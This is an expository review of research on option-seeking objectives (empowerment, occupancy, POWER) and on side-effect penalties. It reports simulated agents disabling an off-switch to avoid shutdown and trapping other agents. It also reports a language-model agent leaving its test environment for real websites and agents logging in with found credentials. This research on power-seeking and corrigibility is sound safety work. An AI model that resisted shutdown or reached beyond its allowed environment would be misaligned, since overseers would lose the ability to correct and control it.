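The researchers calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions and measured the correlation. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They did this first with agents that could share a cell, and then with a rule against overlapping:

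| Discount factor | Agents may overlap | Agents may not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (about one step ahead) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (about 100 steps ahead) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents but eased it for short-sighted ones. When both agents look only about one step ahead, they share an interest in keeping apart, because standing side by side blocks one of each agent's moves. In one position where A stands next to H in a corridor, the rule lowers H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640.

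When agent A is far-sighted, its POWER is highest where it is about to trap agent H in a dead-end corridor, and H has much less POWER in those positions. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the researchers raised the discount factor above 0.9, which corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead.

The negative correlations in the first column arise because each reward depends on the positions of both agents. Whenever one agent moves, the other faces a different set of rewards, even though agents that can overlap never get in each other's way. Trapping H is probably valuable because it gives A more control over the combination of positions that determines the rewards.

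An empowerment-maximizing agent would have a similar incentive if its sensor covered both positions. If the sensor covered only its own position, trapping H would help it only by keeping H out of its way, and it would have to give up some of its own freedom to guard the corridor. The experiment shows which positions are valuable but doesn't measure how often A traps H. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on examples. In a discussion of an earlier part of the series, Harris says the setting is a useful model of the limit case but not really of the transition toward it.

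### Why an obedient neighbor is worth having

According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, unpredictable neighbors lower an agent's empowerment by adding noise, while regular or submissive neighbors allow it to stay high. An agent can make a neighbor predictable by trapping it.

An obedient neighbor can increase an agent's empowerment if the agent's sensor registers what the neighbor does. Suppose an agent can command a neighbor to take any one of four actions. If the neighbor always obeys, the agent has 2 bits of control over it. This falls to 0.45 bits if the neighbor obeys half the time and otherwise picks one of the four actions at random, and to zero if it ignores the commands.

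An empowerment-maximizing agent has a reason to prefer obedient neighbors, but two agents can also control each other. The article describes two agents that take turns sending messages and answer each message in a predictable way. Each can choose which reply it gets, so both have high empowerment, even if the messages mean nothing. But if sending a message uses energy, one agent may stop replying, and the other then loses its control.

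An agent can deal with an unpredictable neighbor by keeping away, as the disk did, or by confining it, which would have the same effect on the noise. An empowerment-maximizing agent favors whichever leaves it with more control. Keeping away probably sacrifices less control in a large space, but confinement may be better in a narrow maze with no other route. The article suggests that agents pursuing only their own empowerment may end up competing with or dominating each other, but it bases this guess on biology and doesn't test it.

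### Acquiring and seizing

The keys, blocks and materials in the earlier experiments belonged to nobody. Saying that an agent seizes resources is a stronger claim than saying that it acquires them, because seizing means taking something another agent holds or needs, which lets the taker reach more states and leaves the other agent able to reach fewer. The experiment with unequal pendulums comes closest to this. The stronger agent gets the better position and the weaker one is constrained, but there is no object to take, and the constraint may be only a side effect of the tendon.

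Each of the other experiments fails to show a different part of the claim. The assistant in Disempower-Grid obstructs a bystander, but on behalf of a user. The corridor in the maze is valuable to an agent that pursues many possible goals, but the researchers inferred this from calculated values. The block-world agent changed its surroundings for its own benefit, but no other agent was present.

A direct test would put two empowerment-maximizing agents in the row with the key and add a second key. An agent whose sensor covers only its own position can't reach any new cells with a second key, so it should leave the spare for the other agent. If it took both, the test could be repeated with the other agent made harmless, for example by letting the two share cells without disturbing each other. If the agent still took the spare key, the cause would probably be a fault in its estimates, but if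 it now left the key, it had been taking it to keep the other agent out.

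## Other objectives that reward open options

Empowerment is one of several objectives that reward an agent for having many possible futures. If agents that maximize the others also avoid death and take useful objects, the behavior comes from seeking options in general. Otherwise, it depends on how empowerment counts possible futures.

### Causal entropic forces

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed one alternative in 2013. They imagined a force that pushes a system toward states with more possible futures. Starting from a state x, one considers every path the system might take over a fixed period and calculates the uncertainty about which path it will take:

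S(x) = −Σ P(path | x) log P(path | x)

The causal entropic force points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and its strength is proportional to how steeply S rises in that direction. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the principle as giving all available future paths the same probability, in which case S is the logarithm of the number of paths.

Unlike empowerment, this formula doesn't subtract noise. On the ring of eight cells, the uncertainty about where the agent will end up is 3 bits whether it chooses its cell or lands on a random one, so a causal entropic force wouldn't steer the agent away from losing control. The formula also doesn't optimize the mix of actions, so it would underestimate the control of the agent with 101 actions.

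In one demonstration, the force acts on a cart with a pole hinged to it and keeps the pole upright. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that this position gives the cart the most choice of future actions. Empowerment-maximizing agents also keep the pole upright in this system.

In the tool-use demonstration, the force acts on a large disk, and a small disk is stuck in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disk knocks a second small disk into the tube, which frees the stuck one, and the large disk can then push the freed disk around. This resembles the experiment with the pushable box, because a disk that can move adds possible futures as long as the calculation includes its position. It is also a simple case of acquisition, since the large disk gains access to an object that was out of its reach.

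Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, called the theory's claim that adaptive behavior maximizes the diversity of future paths "only partially true". Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula gives no force if random disturbances are equally strong everywhere. The uncertainty about a path is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds, and with equal disturbances each step adds the same amount from any state. Ten steps that add 3 bits each make 30 bits whether the pole is upright or hanging down, so S has no slope to produce a force. Kappen concluded that the formula may account for the tool puzzle but not for the balanced pole.

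The objection doesn't apply if one measures only the uncertainty about where the system ends up. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) interprets causal entropic forces this way. The upright position then scores higher, for the same reason that it has high empowerment. The pole demonstration therefore supports option-seeking in this sense, but it is weak evidence for the original formula.

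### Occupying future paths

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should use its options as widely as possible. Their agent maximizes

V(s) = expected sum of γᵗ [αH(A | sₜ) + βH(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

over all future steps t. H(A | s) is the uncertainty about which action the agent itself will take, and H(S′ | s, a) is the uncertainty about where that action will lead. The weights α and β determine how much each counts. With β at zero, as in the main experiments, the agent earns reward only for varying its actions.

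The researchers prove that this is the only measure of occupancy that satisfies three conditions. Rarer paths must count for more, the measure must change smoothly with a path's probability, and the occupancy of a long path must equal the sum of the occupancies of its parts. Mutual information between actions and states fails the last condition, so adding up the empowerment of each step doesn't give the empowerment of the whole path.

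A dead agent has only one action left, which is to stay dead, so its value is zero. With α = 1 and β = 0, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp(γ × expected value of the next state)

Suppose an agent has nine actions everywhere, a discount factor of 0.98 and no risk of dying. Its value is ln 9 / (1 − 0.98), or about 110 nats. If one action in some state is certain to kill it, the agent almost never takes that action. If the action kills it 1 percent of the time, the agent takes it about a third as often as a safe one. At 5 percent, the agent takes it less than one two-hundredth as often. The agent accepts small risks because avoiding them entirely would make its behavior less varied. The greedy empowerment-maximizing agent in the earlier example took a much larger risk just to double the number of cells it could reach.

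### Four rooms and a pole

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested their occupancy-maximizing agent in a grid of four rooms with a food source in a corner of each. The agent loses one unit of energy per step, dies at zero and can store up to 100 units. In episodes of 50,000 steps, it entered all four rooms and visited every cell, except when each visit to a food source gave it little energy. A random agent starved before it had seen much of the grid. A third agent, rewarded for eating, spent most of its time near one food source. This third agent could choose its actions at random 45 percent of the time and still live as long as the occupancy-maximizing agent, which suggests that the occupancy-maximizing agent gives up some safety for variety.

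The researchers also put a greedy empowerment-maximizing agent in this grid. It started with 30 units of energy in the middle of a room and looked five steps ahead, far enough to take other rooms into account. It kept alternating between the middle of the room, which it preferred, and the food, which it went to when its energy was low. The published map shows that it used only a small part of the grid, but the comparison doesn't include survival times or a count of the cells it visited.

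In the cart-pole experiment, an agent dies if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the end of its track. The empowerment-maximizing agent looked ahead three actions, each lasting 0.2 seconds. It kept the pole close to upright and moved along predictable paths, much like an agent rewarded only for staying alive. The occupancy-maximizing agent swung the pole through a wide range of angles, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. They show the difference in maps and videos but don't report how long the empowerment-maximizing agent survived.

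The two agents behave differently because empowerment depends only on what the agent could do, while occupancy depends on the actions it actually takes. Once an empowerment-maximizing agent has found the best state, it has no reason to leave. An occupancy-maximizing agent that always stood still in the middle of the largest room would earn no reward, because its next action would be completely predictable.

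The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the occupancy-maximizing agent plans far ahead and the empowerment-maximizing agent was greedy. But planning wouldn't make the empowerment-maximizing agent keep moving, because the agent that Ji and colleagues trained to plan also settled in the center of its grid after fetching the key.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, found the same contrast when food was uncertain. They used a five-by-five grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Food comes and goes, and the agent must stand on a source to be certain whether it has any. The occupancy-maximizing agent often switched between the two sources. The empowerment-maximizing agent tended to stay at one, where it had more control.

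### What an agent gives up when it only wants variety

Food is the only resource in these experiments, and the occupancy-maximizing agent doesn't hoard it. With a small energy store, the agent had to eat often to stay alive, but it ate less often when Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave it a larger one. In another experiment, a cat chases the agent, a mouse, around a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The mouse often lures the cat around the obstacle and then eats the unguarded food. When the mouse has plenty of energy, it keeps away from the cat, but it risks capture when it is close to starving.

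None of these experiments includes a one-way move that leaves the agent alive, but the formula predicts what would happen. Suppose a one-way door connects two identical rooms. A far-sighted empowerment-maximizing agent in the first room can reach the cells of both. Going through the door would halve the number of cells it can reach and lower its empowerment by 1 bit, so it stays. An occupancy-maximizing agent would have just as many actions per step in the second room, so it loses almost nothing by going through and sooner or later does. It would avoid a one-way door into a closet, though, because it would have fewer actions there on every later step.

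This prediction assumes that walking into a wall doesn't count as an action. If the agent had nine actions in every living state, a closet would be as good as a hall as long as both had food. The designer's definition of an action therefore matters here much as the sensor does for empowerment.

Noise also affects the two objectives differently. When β is positive, the agent earns extra reward for unpredictable outcomes. In a version of the four-room grid where the agent's movements were random in one room, agents with a higher β spent more time there. Agents that looked further ahead were less attracted to the room, because they couldn't reliably find food in it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues say an agent could be drawn to a giant roulette wheel and never stop betting. They also note that a negative β makes the agent prefer predictable outcomes, which approximates empowerment.

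In an experiment that shows how this could affect others, the agent can open or close a fence that confines a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time at β = 0 and almost always at β = 1, because a free pet makes the future less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, although the agent values only the pet's unpredictability. They didn't test a negative β, but an agent with one would probably keep the fence closed. An empowerment-maximizing agent whose sensor covered the pet might do the same, because confining the pet would remove noise.

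An agent that values keeping its options open also isn't necessarily good at finding out which options it has. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared six intrinsic rewards, including versions of empowerment and occupancy, in artificial environments that the agents had to learn from scratch. With few exceptions, a reward for gaining information was best for discovering new states and building an accurate model, and a reward for novelty was best for visiting all states evenly.

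### Options as a means to other goals

An agent with an ordinary goal may also keep its options open, because it needs some of them to reach the goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues studied this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their measure is POWER, which Harris and simonsdsuo also used in the corridor experiment with two agents. If R stands for a randomly drawn reward function, the formula is:

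POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest return the agent can expect from state s under R. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does next, and converts the rest to a reward per step.

Suppose a far-sighted agent can choose one of K end points and stay there, and the reward at each is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of K such numbers averages K/(K + 1), which gives:

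| End points | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 bits |

POWER can't exceed 1 here, while empowerment keeps growing with the number of end points. Both measures rank these states in the same order, but an agent that maximized POWER would have much less reason to add a seventeenth option than one that maximized empowerment.

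The best-known result concerns agents that maximize an ordinary reward, not POWER itself. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one end point, or stay on and choose among three others. Any four different reward values can be assigned to the four end points in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest value is at one of the three end points reached by staying on. A far-sighted agent that acts optimally therefore stays on in three quarters of cases, even though none of the rewards is for survival. The theorems extend this reasoning to environments with a suitable symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

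This gives ordinary agents a reason both to be cautious and to acquire things. A key that opens the way to more end points is useful for most rewards, just as staying switched on is. But the agent keeps its options open only until it can use one to get its reward. If the reward were behind a locked door, an optimal agent would fetch the key and go to the reward, even in a dead end that an empowerment-maximizing agent would avoid.

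A move that leaves more options open isn't always optimal for most rewards. Imagine a slow road to towns A, B and C, and a faster road to A and B only. The slow road leads to a junction with a POWER of 3/4, and the fast road to one with a POWER of 2/3. If rewards are equally likely to favor any town and the agent is only slightly impatient, it takes the fast road whenever A or B is best, which is about two thirds of the time. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves the general point using a different environment with the same two POWER values. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner also softened a claim about an earlier version of the results because one of the relationships it relied on was "a bit tautological".

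A more serious objection is that these theorems don't predict what trained agents will do. They are based on counting reward functions, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Someone who wants an agent to shut down on request would pick one of the six reward arrangements that favor shutting down. The theorems also describe optimal behavior, which training may not produce. Agents can take a long time to learn to fetch a key even when they need it to reach the reward, as in the experiments by Massari and colleagues.

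Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes using such theorems to argue that artificial agents will seek power. The later paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that no leading defense of this idea establishes it strongly enough to support the prediction that AI will disempower humanity. The objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but it means that researchers have to test whether a particular training method produces agents that keep their options open.

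### Empowerment in language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured empowerment in agents not trained to maximize it. These agents use a language model to choose actions based on text descriptions. The researchers estimated how much an agent's next action reveals about a later state, averaged over the situations it encounters. This measure is a form of effective empowerment, so it doesn't show whether the agents try to gain more control.

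Counting states directly doesn't work well with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same place. The method therefore converts texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. It then trains two predictors of future observations, one using only the current observation and the other also using the action. The estimate is the average difference between their scores for the observations that follow.

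The researchers first tested the method on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. Their empowerment estimates for individual states correlated at 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, and an agent that could push the boxes had the most. When agents didn't reason in writing before acting, they performed worse, and their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

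Song and colleagues then applied the method to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Empowerment and performance had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four types of website. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. The correlation across all the WebArena data was only 0.39. These models are much less capable than current ones, so the relationship may have changed.

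High empowerment sometimes reflected useless or unwanted control. In 40 percent of its runs on a simulated copy of Reddit, the Qwen model left the test environment for outside websites such as the real Reddit. That gave it many more possible outcomes and a high empowerment score, but didn't help with its tasks. In customer-service tasks for an airline, larger Qwen models had more empowerment and performed better. But in similar tasks for a shop, where all the models nearly always failed, smaller models had more empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages.

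To see what a high-empowerment action looks like, the researchers changed a shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative figure comes from errors in the approximation. The difference was statistically significant for passwords but not for usernames, which makes sense because a username alone doesn't give access.

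Song and colleagues suggest using such measurements to detect when an agent gains access to restricted systems. The login experiment supports this use, but it isn't evidence that the agents sought control for its own sake, because they had to log in to complete their tasks. To test that, researchers could give agents tasks that don't require a login and check whether they still look for the password.

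### The objectives side by side

The table includes a plain reward for staying alive as a baseline. Where no experiment has tested a behavior, the entry is the formula's prediction or "untested".

| Objective | Avoids death | Avoids one-way losses | Acquires objects | Settles or keeps moving | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Usually | If they reduce what it can reach within its horizon | Keys, blocks and materials, depending on sensor and horizon | Settles | Many simulations, but few success rates |
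| Causal entropic forces | Untested | Untested | Frees a disk with a tool | Keeps a pole upright | Weak: a few demonstrations and a disputed formula |
| Action-state occupancy | Yes, but accepts small risks | Only if it would have fewer actions afterward (predicted) | Food, when it needs energy | Keeps moving | Moderate: several simulations with baselines |
| Ordinary reward, pursued optimally | For most rewards in suitable environments | For most rewards in suitable environments | If they help reach the reward (predicted) | Goes where the reward is | Strong as mathematics, weak as a prediction about trained agents |
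| Reward for staying alive | Yes | Only if they endanger it (predicted) | Food, but not complex tools | Stays near safety | Moderate: a baseline in several simulations |

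## Whether one drive produces both caution and acquisition

Salge and colleagues open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and most would also rather be free than imprisoned. The survey traces both preferences to preparedness, the wish to keep one's options open. In the same spirit, Ji and colleagues list gathering resources, modifying the environment and surviving as behaviors that empowerment maximization should produce. The reasoning has four steps:

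1. The agent ranks states by how many futures it can reach from them.
2. Traps and death reduce that number, so they lower a state's rank.
3. Keys and tools increase it, so they raise a state's rank.
4. One agent that climbs the ranking therefore avoids traps and takes keys.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the premise about keys is false for an agent that looks far enough ahead, and the premise about traps is compatible with more risk-taking than it seems to be.

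### Which futures count

In a deterministic world, an empowerment-maximizing agent ranks states by how many different sensor readings it could have at the end of its horizon, regardless of what happens on the way. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes pairs of states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, even though one gives the agent more control over its path.

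Suppose an agent passes through one of two places and then ends up in one of two others. In one world, its first choice also determines where it ends up, while in another it chooses freely both times. It can follow two paths in the first world and four in the second, but in both it can reach two places after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both worlds. The agent therefore has no reason to gain or protect this extra freedom. The appendix suggests measuring the agent's control over whole trajectories instead.

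### Why a far-sighted agent stops acquiring

Let Rₙ(s) be the set of states that an agent can reach from s within n steps, in a deterministic world where it may stand still. If one action takes it from s to s′, it can reach everything in Rₙ(s′) from s by taking that action first. This requires one extra step, so

Rₙ(s′) ⊆ Rₙ₊₁(s), and therefore Eₙ(s′) ≤ Eₙ₊₁(s)

An action can't raise the agent's empowerment by more than looking one step further ahead from its current state would. Picking up the key in the row of eleven cells raises it by exactly that much. Once the agent has the key, it can reach eight cells from cell 3 with a horizon of five steps. Before picking it up, it can reach the same eight cells with a horizon of six.

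In a finite world, the horizon eventually covers everything the agent could ever reach, and one more step adds nothing. The inequality then becomes

E(s′) ≤ E(s)

for every action the agent can take, so empowerment never rises along a path. This is true whether the sensor covers the whole state or only part of it. The key in the row, which attracts no agent with a horizon of 12 or more steps, is one example.

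Empowerment can still fall. If the sensor covers the whole state, this happens exactly when the agent can't get back from s′ to s. An agent that can get back can still reach every state it could before, while one that can't has lost at least s. A far-sighted agent with this sensor is therefore indifferent among reversible actions and refuses every irreversible one, provided that it can safely stand still.

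An empowerment-maximizing agent may even refuse to take the key, like the agent in the row that couldn't put the key back and whose sensor also detected whether it had the key. With a horizon of 12 or more steps, taking the key would reduce that agent's possible outcomes from 17 to 11, a loss of 0.63 bits.

A three-state example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* confirms that death still has zero empowerment however far ahead the agent looks. Smaller losses matter much less. In a world of 1,000 states, death lowers a far-sighted agent's empowerment by 9.97 bits, while losing access to ten states lowers it by less than 0.02 bits.

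### How acquisition returns

The derivation assumes a horizon with a fixed end, which many agents don't have. In the 2026 experiment by Ji and colleagues, the agent looked about 100 steps ahead and still fetched the key, because its version of empowerment gives more weight to options it can use sooner.

The weighted sum over all horizons from *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* has a similar effect. In the row of eleven cells, with each horizon weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before, picking up the key raises this sum by 0.54 bits, all of it from horizons of four to eight steps. In both cases, the agent takes the key because it gives more weight to the near future than to the distant future.

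The derivation also assumes that the agent loses nothing by waiting, which is false if a rival may take the key, as in the earlier example with two agents. Holding the key, which gives access to 11 cells instead of 6, then protects up to

log₂(11/6) = 0.87 bits

If the rival has a probability q of taking the key on the next turn, the agent's expected empowerment is 0.87q bits higher if it picks up the key now than if it waits. Picking up the key doesn't raise the agent's empowerment above its current level, because an agent next to the key can already reach all 11 cells if it acts in time. The agent takes the key to prevent a loss, which is also why it avoids traps.

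Hunger also leads to acquisition, because an agent that starves if it stands still has to collect food to keep the options it has. A far-sighted agent may therefore acquire nothing in a safe world and a great deal in a dangerous or competitive one.

### The price of caution

An empowerment-maximizing agent will risk death for a large enough gain, like the agent that gambled its 32 cells to reach 64, because death lowers a state's rank by only a finite amount. If an agent has a sure 64 futures (6 bits) and can try to double them to 128 (7 bits) with a probability p of dying, the gamble is worth 7(1 − p) bits on average, since death counts as 0 bits. The agent accepts the gamble when p is below 1/7, or about 14 percent.

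In general, an agent with E bits will double its number of futures at any risk below 1/(E + 1):

| Futures now | Empowerment | Risk of death it accepts to double them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | Up to 1 in 2 |
| 8 | 3 bits | Up to 1 in 4 |
| 64 | 6 bits | Up to 1 in 7 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | Up to 1 in 11 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 bits | Up to 1 in 21 |

An empowerment-maximizing agent with few options is reckless, and it becomes more careful only slowly as its options grow. It maximizes the expected logarithm of its number of futures, which makes it more careful than an agent that maximizes the expected number itself and would accept about a one-half risk of death to double it. But a dead agent still counts as having one future, so death scores log₂ 1, or zero. If death counted as having no futures, it would score minus infinity. The agent would then refuse any risk of death, however small, and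 could hardly act in a world where nothing is perfectly safe.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) defines the "optimistic reward" of an action as its average reward when the outcome is a desired one, multiplied by the probability of that outcome. If the desired outcome is survival, this is exactly what the agent in the gamble maximizes, because it receives no reward when it dies. Death deprives the agent of the reward it would have received by surviving, but carries no further penalty.

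A lasting danger is worse for a greedy agent because the agent compares only the next step each time. Suppose a position has 7 bits of empowerment, calculated with the danger included, and carries a 14 percent risk of death every turn. The agent keeps preferring it to a safe position with 6 bits, since 7 × 0.86 = 6.02. The agent's chance of surviving 20 turns there is about 5 percent.

A planning agent that maximizes the discounted sum of its empowerment is much more careful here, because death would cost it all the bits it expects to collect later. It chooses the dangerous position only if the risk per turn is below

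(1 − γ) / 6γ

which is about 1 in 600 for a discount factor of 0.99. Planning makes no difference to a one-time risk, though. The agent then compares 7 bits per turn for the rest of its life with 6 bits per turn, and the limit is again 1 in 7.

A designer can make the agent more cautious by adding a penalty for death. With a penalty of D bits, the limit in the original gamble becomes 1/(7 + D), so making the agent refuse a 1 percent risk would take a penalty of 93 bits. Salge and colleagues expected empowerment to be one of several complementary motivations. None of the lava and predator experiments offered an agent a gamble with known odds, so nobody has measured how closely real agents follow these limits.

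### Separating the two by design

A designer who wants caution without acquisition can't get it by having the agent minimize empowerment instead. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, discuss an earlier proposal to prevent side effects this way, since an agent with more control tends to have larger effects. They object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. They also object that an agent that only minimized its empowerment would have a reason to walk into traps and would do best by dying.

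The two methods that separate caution from acquisition give the agent an ordinary task and penalize changes in its options. They measure these changes against a baseline, such as the options the agent would have had if it had stayed inactive. The designer can choose whether to penalize lost options, gained options or both.

The first method, attainable utility preservation, comes from Turner and his coauthors. It uses a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

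penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the task, and λ is the weight on the penalty. An action that halved the agent's ability to pursue every goal would incur a penalty of 0.5λ, and so would an action that increased it by half.

The auxiliary goals can be random. In one test, five random reward functions were enough to make the agent avoid a side effect. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) stresses that random functions contain no information about the reward the designer should have specified. The method works anyway because many goals depend on the same options. A robot that breaks a machine, for example, becomes worse at every goal that requires the machine.

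The second method is relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It asks how easily the agent can get to each state. The reachability R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, smaller the longer it needs to get there, and 0 if it never can. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline, the penalty is

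d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

This penalty counts only losses, because the maximum sets every gain to zero. Replacing the maximum with the absolute value |R(s′; x) − R(s; x)| penalizes gains too. The agent maximizes its task reward minus β times the penalty.

Unlike empowerment, both methods detect which options have changed. Suppose an agent can reach 50 of 100 states, and an action swaps ten of them for ten others. Its empowerment stays at log₂ 50. If travel time doesn't matter, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.1 for the ten lost states, and the version that also counts gains gives 0.2. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi with a vase. A penalty for reduced empowerment might not count the loss of the sushi.

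The row of eleven cells shows how the designs differ, although neither method uses bits. The table gives the change in the agent's score, in bits, compared with doing nothing. The agent starts in cell 3 without the key and looks five steps ahead, except in the rival case, where its horizon covers the whole row.

| Action | Maximize empowerment | Penalize losses | Penalize losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
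| Take the key | +0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Take the key just before a rival does | +0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Enter a sealed one-cell trap | −2.81 | −2.81 | −2.81 |
| Disable an off-switch just before shutdown | +2.81 | 0 | −2.81 |

All three designs avoid the trap, but they treat the off-switch differently. An agent that is about to be shut down will have no options if it does nothing. Disabling the switch is a gain compared with doing nothing, even though it only preserves the options the agent has now. A penalty on losses alone therefore doesn't discourage the agent from disabling the switch when this helps with its task. Turner and colleagues also penalize gains because people can't correct an agent that keeps them from switching it off.

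### Which agents disable the off-switch

Turner and colleagues tested seven agents in five small gridworlds. In the off-switch world, the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, but the episode ends early unless the agent disables the switch within its first two steps. In the best possible result, the agent lets the shutdown happen and earns nothing.

The other four worlds each test a different side effect: pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, or stopping a pallet unrelated to the agent's task. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, and those with auxiliary goals used 30 random ones and a λ of 0.67.

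| Agent | Penalty covers | Baseline | Disables the off-switch | Other side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Losses and gains | Doing nothing from this step on | No | None |
| Inaction variant | Losses and gains | Never having acted | No | Puts the vase back |
| Starting-state variant | Losses and gains | The starting state | Yes | Stops the pallet |
| Decrease-only variant | Losses | Doing nothing from this step on | Yes | None |
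| Relative reachability | Losses | Never having acted | Yes | Puts the vase back |
| Model-free variant | Losses and gains | Doing nothing for one step | Yes | None |
| No penalty | Nothing | None | Yes | Corners the crate, bumps into the person |

The most informative comparison is between the full method and the decrease-only variant, which differ only in whether they count gains. Both left the crate retrievable and the person unharmed, but only the full method left the switch alone.

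The model-free variant shows that a penalty that counts gains isn't enough to deter an agent from disabling its off switch if the penalty misses delayed effects. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 under that goal. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling the switch is worth 249, so the penalty, which is the difference between the two, is only 1. A planning agent instead simulates doing nothing for several steps, by which time it would be off, so the penalty for disabling the switch rises to about 250.

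Krakovna and her coauthors ran their own version of the off-switch test, with 20 training runs per penalty. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, agents trained with either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but not if it also counted gains. This confirms the main result with a different implementation. The result didn't hold in another off-switch world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, so it also depends on how the designer represents a shutdown.

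The two papers report different results when the starting state is the baseline. All of Krakovna's agents with this baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible, while the variant that Turner and his coauthors tested disabled it. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. Krakovna's team tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one for each case. Turner's starting-state variant also stopped disabling the switch once the penalty weight, λ, was above 1.

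The results show that an agent can be cautious without being rewarded for acquiring options, and that caution alone doesn't make an agent passive. In another of Krakovna's worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Agents that measured their lost options from the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Krakovna and her coauthors expect that maximizing empowerment would cause the same interference. This fits the far-sighted agent that senses the whole state, which has a reason to prevent any irreversible loss, even one that somebody else wants.

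### Objections to the penalties

Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains in what an agent can reach may keep it from making desirable changes. A robot whose task is to build a bridge would be penalized for every place the bridge allows it to reach. The designer can make the penalty small enough for the task reward to outweigh it, but a smaller penalty also does less to deter side effects.

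The right penalty weight, λ, is hard to find. In the gridworlds that Turner and his coauthors used, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, which removes every later option and brings a penalty of λ. An agent with λ above 1 therefore never goes to the goal. The model-free and starting-state variants left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, so a penalty large enough to make them safe also kept them from the goal. The full method did better because of what it compared, not because its penalty was larger.

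Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and her coauthors describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to define a suitable baseline for every task.

Both methods are also difficult to use outside small worlds. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world of 10,000 states has 100 million pairs. Attainable utility preservation needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, but the agent still has to learn all of them. Overman and Bayati (2026) build on the attainable utility penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They note that the original version requires these value functions, has no principled way to choose λ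 and doesn't guarantee any particular rate of violations.

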